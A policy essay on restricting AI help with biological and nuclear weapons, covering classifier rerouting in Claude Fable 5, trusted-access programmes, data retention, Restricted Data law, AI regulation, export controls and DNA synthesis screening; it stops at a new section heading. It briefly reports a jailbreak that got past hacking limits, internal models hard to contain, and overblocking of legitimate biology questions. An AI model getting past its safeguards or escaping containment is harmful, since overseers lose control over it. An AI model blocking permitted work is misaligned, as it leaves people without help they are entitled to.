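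Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked. When a classifier detected a biology question, a weaker Opus model answered it instead. At launch, Anthropic called its safeguards "stricter than would be ideal" and expected them to frustrate some people.

AI researchers quickly criticized the rerouting, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*, which notes that Anthropic was promoting Fable 5 as a tool for drug discovery and scientific research. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Blocking therefore also drives away customers, which gives Anthropic both a commercial and a scientific reason to loosen the rules.

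Anthropic retrained the biology classifier in August, and in its tests about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model. If the new version still catches what it should, roughly six in seven of the original redirections were unnecessary by the company's own later standard. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research, but the announcement doesn't say how many it misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made the model less safe.

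The change mostly helped people outside research. Fable 5 can now interpret laboratory results for patients, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical work. It still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic concedes that professional biologists and drug developers therefore can't yet use it for their work. The company kept these limits because its assessments found that Fable 5 could give a malicious user significant uplift.

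Later that month, Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists free or discounted subscriptions for a year. Physicists and mathematicians could use Fable 5 with these subscriptions, but biologists and chemists had to use Opus models for their professional work. Biologists therefore still had capable AI, but it was weaker than what colleagues in other fields could use, even though biology is where Anthropic expects AI to do the most good.

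The number of interruptions is a poor measure of the harm they do. A student who gets a slightly worse explanation of cell division loses very little, but a health official interrupted during an outbreak may lose much more, because there is no time to apply for an exemption. In spring 2026, a cruise ship from Argentina had an outbreak of Andes hantavirus, a known but fairly rare virus. By 12 May there were 11 confirmed or probable cases and three deaths among 147 passengers and crew, according to KFF's *The Hantavirus Outbreak Is a Test Case* (2026).

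People managing an outbreak like that need answers to virology questions, such as how the virus spreads and how it makes people ill. An access programme can help them only if they joined before the outbreak or can join within hours. A national body such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention could enrol its staff in advance, but a small local health department might not think of applying until it had patients.

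### What the access programmes require

Anthropic has built its access programme gradually. In July 2026 it invited rare disease researchers to apply for grants and said that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. By late August it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that lets life science professionals use its strongest class of models. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program. It provides the latest model in that strongest class, Claude Mythos 5.2, to organizations it has vetted.

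OpenAI offers several kinds of access. Its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organizations for details about themselves and their planned uses. For GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life sciences model, a staff member reviews each application. OpenAI's *Request access* lists legitimate scientific research among the principles for choosing applicants. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work, and considers how well an institution handles biological safety and security before loosening those safeguards.

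A fourth programme, OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, offers free use of GPT-Rosalind for work on defence against disease, such as modelling epidemics, watching for outbreaks and developing medical countermeasures.

Google's programme has a similar purpose. In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced that it was giving trusted researchers its latest AI systems to speed up the design of vaccines and other countermeasures. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that governments and biosecurity organizations would also get wider access, and the company had formed more than 15 partnerships in the previous year.

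| Programme | Who can get access | What they can use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification Program | Life science professionals | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
| Anthropic, rare disease grants | Researchers with accepted projects | Opus and other approved models, with possible exemptions from classifiers |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations | OpenAI's main models for biological work |
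| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind preview | Eligible institutions | OpenAI's most capable life sciences model |
| OpenAI, Special Access Program | Selected institutions with service agreements | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Researchers, public health teams and mission-driven organizations | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects |
| Google DeepMind, bioresilience initiative | Trusted researchers, governments and biosecurity partners | Google's latest AI systems |

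OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that as AI becomes more capable in biology, the institutions that prevent, detect and respond to biological threats need equally powerful tools, and that AI should give them an advantage. The argument is strongest for work such as modelling an epidemic or detecting an outbreak early, which would be of little use to an attacker. A company could offer AI help with such work to almost anyone. Checks on users matter more for vaccine research, because it can require detailed knowledge of how a pathogen causes disease.

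Most of these programmes assess an organization or a proposed project. This can show that a laboratory exists, does real science and looks after its materials, but it shows much less about what each person there will ask the model a year later.

### Why a question doesn't reveal its purpose

Companies check users because their classifiers can't tell from a question alone whether the user has a legitimate purpose. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. Captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, came from research on a snake venom that makes blood pressure collapse. People studying the venom as a poison or as a medicine could have asked many of the same questions.

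A person's credentials are better evidence than the question alone, but they don't reveal intent either. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before he could be tried. Any access programme for biodefence researchers would probably have admitted him, and he already had the practical skills that most novices lack.

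The risk from insiders also grows with the size of a programme. If one approved scientist in 100,000 would misuse a model, a programme with 1,000 members would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, one with 10,000 members about a 10% chance, and one with 100,000 members about a 63% chance. This rate is invented, and the true one may be much lower, but the chance rises with membership whatever the rate is. A company that admits more laboratories for fairness also admits more people it can't fully assess.

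Checks are still worth keeping despite the risk from insiders, because a public model with the same abilities would be open to those insiders and to millions of other people. But approved users should still face some limits. A laboratory that develops antibodies doesn't need help with every kind of pathogen, so the AI company can unlock only what the project requires and investigate requests that fall far outside it.

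Checks on users also make approved accounts more valuable to thieves. Criminals already resell ordinary access to the leading models, and an account with looser biology rules would be worth more to anyone who wanted the restricted capabilities. If a thief takes over such an account, its user is no longer the person the company checked. The company would have to detect the change from how the account is used, so it needs records of that use.

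### Records and privacy

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept the requests sent to its Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that the rule applies on every platform that offers these models, and that the company keeps the records for safety purposes. The rule mainly affects organizations that had arranged for zero data retention, because Anthropic already kept ordinary subscribers' conversations.

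Those organizations may have good reasons for not wanting records kept. A drug company's questions can reveal a compound it hasn't patented yet, and a hospital's questions can include patient details. Stored conversations like these are also attractive to thieves. But the covert platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 also relied on zero retention.

Keeping conversations for thirty days is a compromise that gives investigators something to read without storing everything indefinitely. That is short compared with the weeks or months that Anthropic thinks a non-expert would need for a biological weapon. If reviewers first became suspicious at the end of a three-month project, they would find only the last month of conversations, unless an earlier warning had led someone to save the rest.

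Anthropic is working on an arrangement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that might ease the conflict. The customer stores the conversations on its own systems, and automated safety monitoring runs there, so Anthropic considers it compatible with zero data retention. This would suit a drug company that trusts Anthropic's safety work but doesn't want to hand over its research. But because the customer holds the evidence, a suspect who runs its computer systems could tamper with the records, and investigators need some way to tell whether anyone has altered or deleted them.

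### Who gets left out

A small laboratory's research may be just as valuable as a large drug company's and no more dangerous, but, unlike the company, the laboratory may have no lawyers to negotiate a contract, safety officers to describe its facilities or security staff to protect its accounts. OpenAI's Special Access Program is open only to selected institutions that already have service agreements with OpenAI. Anthropic's free science plan excludes independent scientists and small commercial laboratories, because the person who registers must lead a research group at an academic or nonprofit institution, or hold an equivalent post.

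Laboratories in poor countries face the same obstacles with less money. Mythos 5.2 costs $16 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a user sends and $80 per million that it writes. A project that sent 100 million tokens and received 10 million would cost $2,400, a small expense for a rich university but a serious one for some public laboratories. A reviewer in California may also find it harder to verify an institution with a sparse website and no well-known partners, and could easily judge it risky just because it is unfamiliar.

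Besides being unfair, excluding these laboratories may delay the discovery of an outbreak, because some of them work where new diseases are likely to appear. A scientist who can't get approval can also download an open-weight model that is some months behind the leading ones, so very strict admission rules would move some legitimate research to models that no company monitors.

Granting access project by project is one way to admit smaller groups, because the reviewer can judge a specific piece of work instead of a whole institution's trustworthiness. Anthropic describes a small nonprofit that studies extremely rare genetic diseases and uses Claude to analyse experiments and draft documents for regulators. Few people would regard that work as dangerous, and a reviewer could approve it without inspecting a large security department. But somebody has to read each application, so expanding this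 approach requires more reviewers. Companies could share the work by accepting each other's checks, though one company's mistaken approval would then give access to the others' models too.

### Controls on biological data

Checking who uses a chatbot does little to restrict access to specialized biological models, which developers train on DNA, proteins and laboratory measurements. University groups build many of these models and often publish the weights, so there may be no user accounts to check. Some researchers therefore want to control the data used to train them.

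One proposal would sort biological data into "biosecurity data levels", modeled on the biosafety levels that determine how carefully laboratories handle different microbes. Most data would remain open, with tighter controls on the small share that could best help a model learn what makes a pathogen more dangerous. Scientists who needed the most sensitive data would first have to show a legitimate purpose, and might have to work with it on secure computers without taking a copy away.

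Some developers already voluntarily leave sensitive data out of training. The Arc Institute, a research organization in California, excluded viruses that infect animals and plants from the training data of Evo 2, its model of genomes. But anyone with suitable data can train a published model further, so leaving data out works much better if the missing data are hard to get. The same is true of the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues tested on language models.

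Much of the relevant data is already public, and copies can't be recalled, so the proposal would mostly apply to new data. Restricting that data could still be worthwhile, since measuring how pathogens behave is slow and expensive, and an attacker who can't download the measurements may be unable to make them.

Scientists have other reasons to object. Open data lets them check each other's results, and many share data quickly during an outbreak because a delay of even a few weeks can lead to deaths. The same measurements can also help predict which variants of a virus a vaccine should cover. Lewis and colleagues' doubts about drawing a clear line around harmful facts apply to data too, because a harmless dataset can become sensitive when combined with another. A public list of the most restricted data would also show attackers what to look for, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

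Rules in a single country would not cover databases elsewhere, and small laboratories would again find the paperwork hardest. These objections are strong against broad controls but weaker against a narrow top level that covers only new and unusually sensitive data, with fast access during outbreaks and reviewers who answer to more than one country.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

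Axios reported in November 2026 that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

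Much of that debate was about whether the companies could control the models, because the models had been hard to contain in internal tests. Keeping a model internal clearly helps prevent misuse by people. Outsiders can't ask it for help with a weapon, and distilling it is much harder, so open-weight developers might take longer to reproduce its abilities.

Withholding a model offers less protection when more people inside the company can use it. Internal use can include thousands of employees as well as contractors, and Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for about 50,000 people on its contractor platforms for almost a year. A company that withholds a model because of its abilities in biology also needs to restrict its own staff's access to those abilities and record who uses them. If the model were stolen, the copy would be as dangerous as one stolen from a company that sold access.

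Withholding a model also gives its owner an advantage over everyone else. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes early-stage drug development work that the company did with its Mythos and Opus models while it was still blocking customers from using its most capable model for life science research. The company called access for scientists one of its highest priorities, and it has since opened a programme to provide it. But if a company kept such a model to itself for years, it could make discoveries that other laboratories couldn't make, or couldn't check. It would then profit from a restriction it had imposed for safety, and outsiders would find it hard to tell when the danger no longer justified the restriction.

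## What can the law restrict?

In the United States, nuclear weapons information can be legally secret even if a private citizen worked it out from library books. Biological information has no such status, so governments have tried to limit it through research funding, journal editors and export rules. Laws on AI models are newer, and most of those in force require companies to describe and report dangers but not to get approval before a release.

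### Restricted Data

American nuclear secrecy began voluntarily in 1940, when physicists agreed to withhold papers on nuclear fission that might help Germany. One of these papers concerned a promising material for reactors. German scientists tested the same material, wrongly concluded that it was unsuitable and, as Quist recounts in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, spent the rest of the war on an alternative they could never get enough of.

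But the lack of publications also alerted a Soviet physicist to the American work. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) describes how the young G. N. Flyorov looked through foreign journals in 1942 and noticed that the names of leading physicists had vanished. He concluded that the Americans had made their research secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

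After the war, Congress took over from physicists in deciding what nuclear information to restrict. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and controlled only the related technical information. Legislators found it hard to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying pushed them towards tighter control. The final Act created a legal category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 explicitly added weapon design to the definition, but also made it easier to release information to industry and to other countries.

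Most classified information becomes secret when an official decides that it should, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, so lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". The government can only choose whether to release it. Quist points out that people without a security clearance could work out Restricted Data by themselves and then have no right to possess it. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who discloses such data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or help a foreign nation faces up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intend that result. The Attorney General can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

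Officials have usually limited the spread of weapons information by asking for voluntary cooperation. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on uranium enrichment at the Commission's request.

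Later rules made the doctrine less automatic. Under Energy Department regulations from 1998, privately generated information counts as Restricted Data only if the secretary or deputy secretary personally decides so in writing. A secretary first made such a decision in June 2001.

### The Progressive case

The government has sued only one private party for refusing to keep Restricted Data secret. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, and he wanted to show that official secrecy gave the public a false sense of security. The government asked a federal court to forbid publication. It conceded that some of the information was public, but argued that the article was dangerous because it explained certain concepts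 together for the first time.

On 26 March 1979 Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, which stopped publication while the case continued. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He compared publishing the article to revealing troop movements in wartime, one of the few things the Supreme Court had said a government could stop the press from printing. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

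The magazine appealed. That September, before the appeals court ruled, another Madison newspaper printed a letter containing essentially the same information. The government dropped the suit, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November. Under a final settlement in 1980, the government agreed not to prosecute anyone and released about 95% of the court papers it had kept secret. The magazine had to pay its own legal costs of about $250,000.

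The injunction delayed the article by about half a year. Every interested government could also learn from it that American officials considered the article accurate enough to go to court to block it.

Because the case ended early, no higher court decided whether the born-secret doctrine can bind people who used only public sources. It is also unclear whether the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data to "any individual or person" covers publishing it to the public. Warren thought it did, but other courts don't have to follow a single district judge, and the House Committee on Government Operations found that the record of Congress's debates didn't settle the question.

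### Could a model's answer be Restricted Data?

In *AI "Born Secret"?*, Princeton researchers Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson argue that the law could restrict what language models reveal about nuclear weapons. The government's theory in the *Progressive* case, that public facts can become restricted when combined, fits language models well because they are especially good at combining scattered facts. Zhang and Henderson see a high chance that a court would hold a developer liable for an answer that explained how to build a nuclear bomb, even if every fact in it came from a public source. They also say the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could issue a subpoena to find out what a suspect model reveals.

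Zhang and Henderson think that if a company can stop its hosted model from revealing nuclear secrets, only the answers containing those secrets might be Restricted Data, not the model itself. Open-weight models carry more legal risk because their developers can't filter what other people's copies produce. If users could retrieve nuclear secrets from the weights, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data from the moment training put the information there. Publishing them would then be an illegal disclosure that nobody could reverse.

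The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. Skilled testers can still get past the safeguards on hosted models, so whether anyone "can stop the model" is a matter of degree. The distinction would also have extreme consequences for open models. If a file of weights counted as Restricted Data, the developer's staff would need security clearances to handle it, and the company might learn this only after training the model.

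The law also requires the person disclosing the data to have reason to expect harm. Warren treated this requirement as more or less met once he had found the information dangerous. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a court could do the same with AI developers, especially those that have publicly warned about nuclear risks from their models. Perversely, a company that never tested its model or never published the results would then be safer in court than one that warned the public.

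There are other reasons to doubt that liability is as likely as Zhang and Henderson think. They rely heavily on one district court's preliminary ruling. They also repeat the exaggeration that the government classified John Aristotle Phillips's student paper on bomb design. The 1998 regulations are a poor fit for AI, because a cabinet secretary can't personally review the answers of a model with millions of users. The Energy Department would have to make general rules instead. Zhang and Henderson recommend a similar approach, with clear thresholds and a way for smaller developers to get their models tested. Large companies can already talk to officials privately.

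### The free speech objection

The First Amendment makes it very hard for the American government to stop a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. The press lawyer Floyd Abrams told the House committee that Congress could not excuse the government from proving this just by labelling a subject restricted.

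The *Progressive* injunction looks weak by Stewart's standard. Warren reasoned that the article might help a country develop a weapon faster, though the country would still need a large industry to build one. That harm is neither certain nor immediate.

The objection is weaker against a rule about a hosted model's output to customers. A bomb design sent privately to one person adds nothing to public debate, and no human author chose to express it. Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it was.

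Developers who publish weights have a stronger First Amendment claim because they are publishing something. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People don't read billions of weights to exchange ideas, though researchers do learn from studying them. A ban on releasing a whole model would also prevent a large amount of harmless use to block a few answers, and courts tend to dislike such broad restrictions. A narrow rule against sharing nuclear weapon designs would probably survive a legal challenge more easily than a rule that made the entire model secret.

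### Why biology has no equivalent

No law makes biological knowledge secret from the moment it is created. The US government can classify research it controls, but since 1985 its policy has been to leave unclassified basic research unrestricted. Other laws limit who may possess certain dangerous organisms. It is also a federal crime to teach someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends or knows that the person will use the lesson for a violent crime. A scientist writing for colleagues has no such intent, and an AI company rarely knows what a user plans to do.

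The weakness of these controls became obvious in 2011, when two research groups funded by the US National Institutes of Health submitted papers on H5N1 bird flu to *Science* and *Nature*. Ron Fouchier led one group in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. In December the government asked the journals to leave out details that might help someone misuse the work. It acted on the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts.

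The journals had no legal duty to agree. Their editors would consider cuts if the government could get the full papers to scientists who needed them, but no system for this existed, and export rules and freedom of information law made one hard to create. In January 2012 leading flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work. A World Health Organization meeting in February favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The American panel then reviewed revised versions and changed its advice at the end of March, voting unanimously to support publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

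The only binding control in the dispute came from the Netherlands. The Dutch government told Fouchier that sending his paper to an American journal was an export of sensitive technology that required a licence under European Union rules. He replied that those rules exempt basic research, but he applied anyway and received the licence in April. A Dutch court later sided with the government, but an appeals court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds, so the courts never finally settled whether the exemption covered his work.

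As with Morland's article, the information came out in full after some months. The US government responded mainly by tightening the conditions on its grants. A March 2012 policy required agencies to review certain research for possible misuse. Grant conditions work on university laboratories, which depend on public money, but have little effect on AI companies that pay for their own models.

In 2012, journal editors couldn't easily show the sensitive part of a paper only to readers with a good reason to see it. A company that hosts its model can come closer to doing this through trusted access, at least until someone publishes a comparable model.

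### The rules aimed at models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order and a national security memorandum on AI. Several other rules or voluntary commitments apply to the most advanced models.

| Rule | Does it bind? | Whom it covers | Biological and nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Not on companies | Developers of models with notable hacking ability | No specific duties, since its tests concern hacking |
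| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, June 2026 | On federal agencies | The national security agencies | Mainly about the government's own use of AI |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Six large companies | General commitments on audits and internal controls |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Yes | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Publish how they assess and reduce the risk of expert-level help with such weapons, and report serious incidents |
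| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Much the same large developers | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Companies offering general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for the most capable | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks |
| EU code of practice | Only by choice | Companies that sign it | Treat help with such weapons as a systemic risk, and decide in advance what level is unacceptable |

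The executive order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a powerful model before release, as Cameron (2026) reports in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. Officials will use secret tests to decide which models qualify. Forrest (2026), in *When Models Are so Capable They Can’t Be Released*, notes that the benchmarks may never become public, which would make it hard for developers to know in advance whether the order applies to their models. A model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order, though the order could still help with biology indirectly by getting officials used to examining models early.

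The September accord is broader but just as voluntary. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a way to work with the companies instead of regulating them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

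Under California's law, a company that breaks its own published safety plan can be fined up to $1 million, but no state official has to approve a model. The law also doesn't cover information from a model if people can already find it in much the same form elsewhere. This exclusion reflects the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing sources, but it leaves out the help a model gives by selecting and explaining public facts.

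Earlier, in 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable if their models caused mass casualties through such weapons, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the toughest proposals in American states failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice became law. Zhang and Henderson argue that the Atomic Energy Act may leave states no room to regulate nuclear information at all. That argument threatens laws restricting model outputs about nuclear bombs more than laws requiring companies to publish their safety plans. It doesn't apply to biology, where there is no federal secrecy law for state laws to conflict with.

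The EU has the strongest powers of any authority in the table. Its code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy the AI Act by other means. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall of an open-weight model would only stop further official downloads.

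### Eighteen days of export controls

The most forceful American action against a released model relied on export control law, which Congress had not written for AI. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from accessing both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it cut off access for everyone.

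The department apparently imposed the controls because of hacking, not biology. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* says the department had reportedly learned of a jailbreak that got past the models' limits on hacking. The department restored access for selected partners on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, after Anthropic made progress on its safeguards.

The institute, an advocacy group that supports the administration, approves of the action but thinks it left a gap. The order reportedly named only those two models, so it didn't cover a more capable successor that may have finished training the same month. LawAI, a legal research organization, criticizes the government for improvising with powers of doubtful legality and giving the company no due process, and wants Congress to legislate.

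Both criticisms seem right, but the episode showed that the government can get a hosted model switched off quickly without a new law. Forrest points out that acting after release won't always work, particularly for open-source models. US export rules also mostly exempt information already public. A January 2025 rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it before companies had to comply.

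### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced models. None is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

The bills differ mainly in what happens if the government does nothing. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would let the government block a model but would set no binding federal safety standards. Officials would have to recognize the danger in time and justify their decision without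 a fixed standard to cite. Both bills rely on independent organizations to check the models.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or even used them internally. This would close the gap the America First Policy Institute complains about. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A separate emergency power would apply to models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

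The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models keep catching up at their usual pace, the public could download models as capable as today's best hosted ones before the main rules apply.

A bill's definition of the models it covers matters as much as the power to block them. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defined catastrophic risk to include contributing to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. According to the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), that version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Computing power is a convenient threshold because it is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it can miss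 smaller models that learned from stronger ones through distillation, as well as specialized biological models, which usually need much less computing. Separate bills would regulate the makers of custom DNA.

### Models from other countries

A country can regulate a foreign developer that wants customers there. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The July version of FRONTIER covered any developer operating in "interstate or foreign commerce". A government can also forbid its agencies to use a model, stop domestic cloud companies from hosting it and order domestic websites to delete the model's files.

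These restrictions don't reach a developer with no business in the country, or a copy that somebody has already downloaded. American restrictions on downloading would also face a constitutional problem. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made the post office hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it, because the law interfered with the addressee's right to receive information. It is an open question whether that right extends to model weights.

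Existing treaties were written to restrict governments and weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop biological weapons or help others acquire them, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognized nuclear powers to help other countries acquire nuclear weapons. The United States and China belong to both. Neither treaty has a rule about a private company publishing a general-purpose model that contains some information about virology or physics.

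The United States and China have agreed on little that would fill the gap. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that doesn't address what chatbots tell the public. Axios reported that after a summit in September 2026 the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. After meeting Xi in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The two governments have announced no limit on releasing open-weight models and no shared test for biological or nuclear risk. Either government could at least use the incident channel to warn the other about a dangerous model, and a warning would be most useful before anyone published the weights.

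## What can stop an attack once the information is out?

An attacker who has all the information still needs an organism or a toxin for a biological weapon, or highly enriched uranium or plutonium for a nuclear one. Governments and companies can control these materials whatever people learn from AI models, and if a disease does spread, doctors and health officials can limit the harm. Nuclear controls are decades old, and international inspectors check compliance. Biological controls are less developed. In the United States, checks on custom-made DNA became a firm condition of federal research money only in November 2026.

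### Checks on custom DNA

American companies and university laboratories can order custom DNA and receive it within days. Before shipping an order, the manufacturer can check whether the sequence is linked to a dangerous organism or toxin, and whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for it. These checks, called synthesis screening, let the manufacturer block a sale to someone with no good scientific reason to buy (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025). The manufacturer can investigate a specific product, a paying customer and a delivery address, whereas an AI company has to guess a user's purpose from the wording of a question.

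DNA companies began screening voluntarily. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that the technology could be misused, and within a few years private groups had developed screening software for the companies, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). An industry consortium later agreed on a common procedure for checking orders and customers. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team found that screening software needed repair to deal with AI-designed sequences, and repaired it (The Washington Times, 2025).

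On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, describes the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Manufacturers must design the benchtop machines to reject jobs that haven't passed the software screening.

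The policy takes full effect in October 2027. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to supervise their laboratories. But the policy applies only to people and organizations that take federal research money, and a later administration can change it.

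### The bills in Congress

A law could cover the whole American market. In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. It would apply to any company that makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to customers in the United States, and to anyone who makes or resells synthesis machines for that market. The bill would include foreign companies, because its definition depends on where the customer is.

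The bill gives the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules. Companies would have to screen orders against an official list and verify their customers, and auditors would test the companies at random intervals. Penalties for breaking the rules could reach $750,000 for a company and $500,000 for an individual. To limit the burden on ordinary research, the bill allows faster reviews for universities with a good record and exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks.

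The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. A bipartisan House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither had become law by mid-November, when NTI urged the sponsors to merge the two and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

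The House has passed a milder bill, H.R. 3029, which directs NIST to research better screening methods and standards. It authorizes $5 million a year for five years and does not require companies to screen anything. The Republican managing the bill told the House on 20 July that NIST "does not regulate industry", according to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026). The bill went to a Senate committee the next day.

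Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of a June open letter that the think tank helped organize, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The AI executives could easily support the rule because it would put the work on a different industry. The manufacturers' support is better evidence that the requirement is workable, although companies that already pay for screening would also benefit if their competitors had to.

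American rules could influence companies elsewhere. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market. This could work faster than negotiating a treaty, at least with companies that want American customers.

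### Samples, outbreaks and medicines

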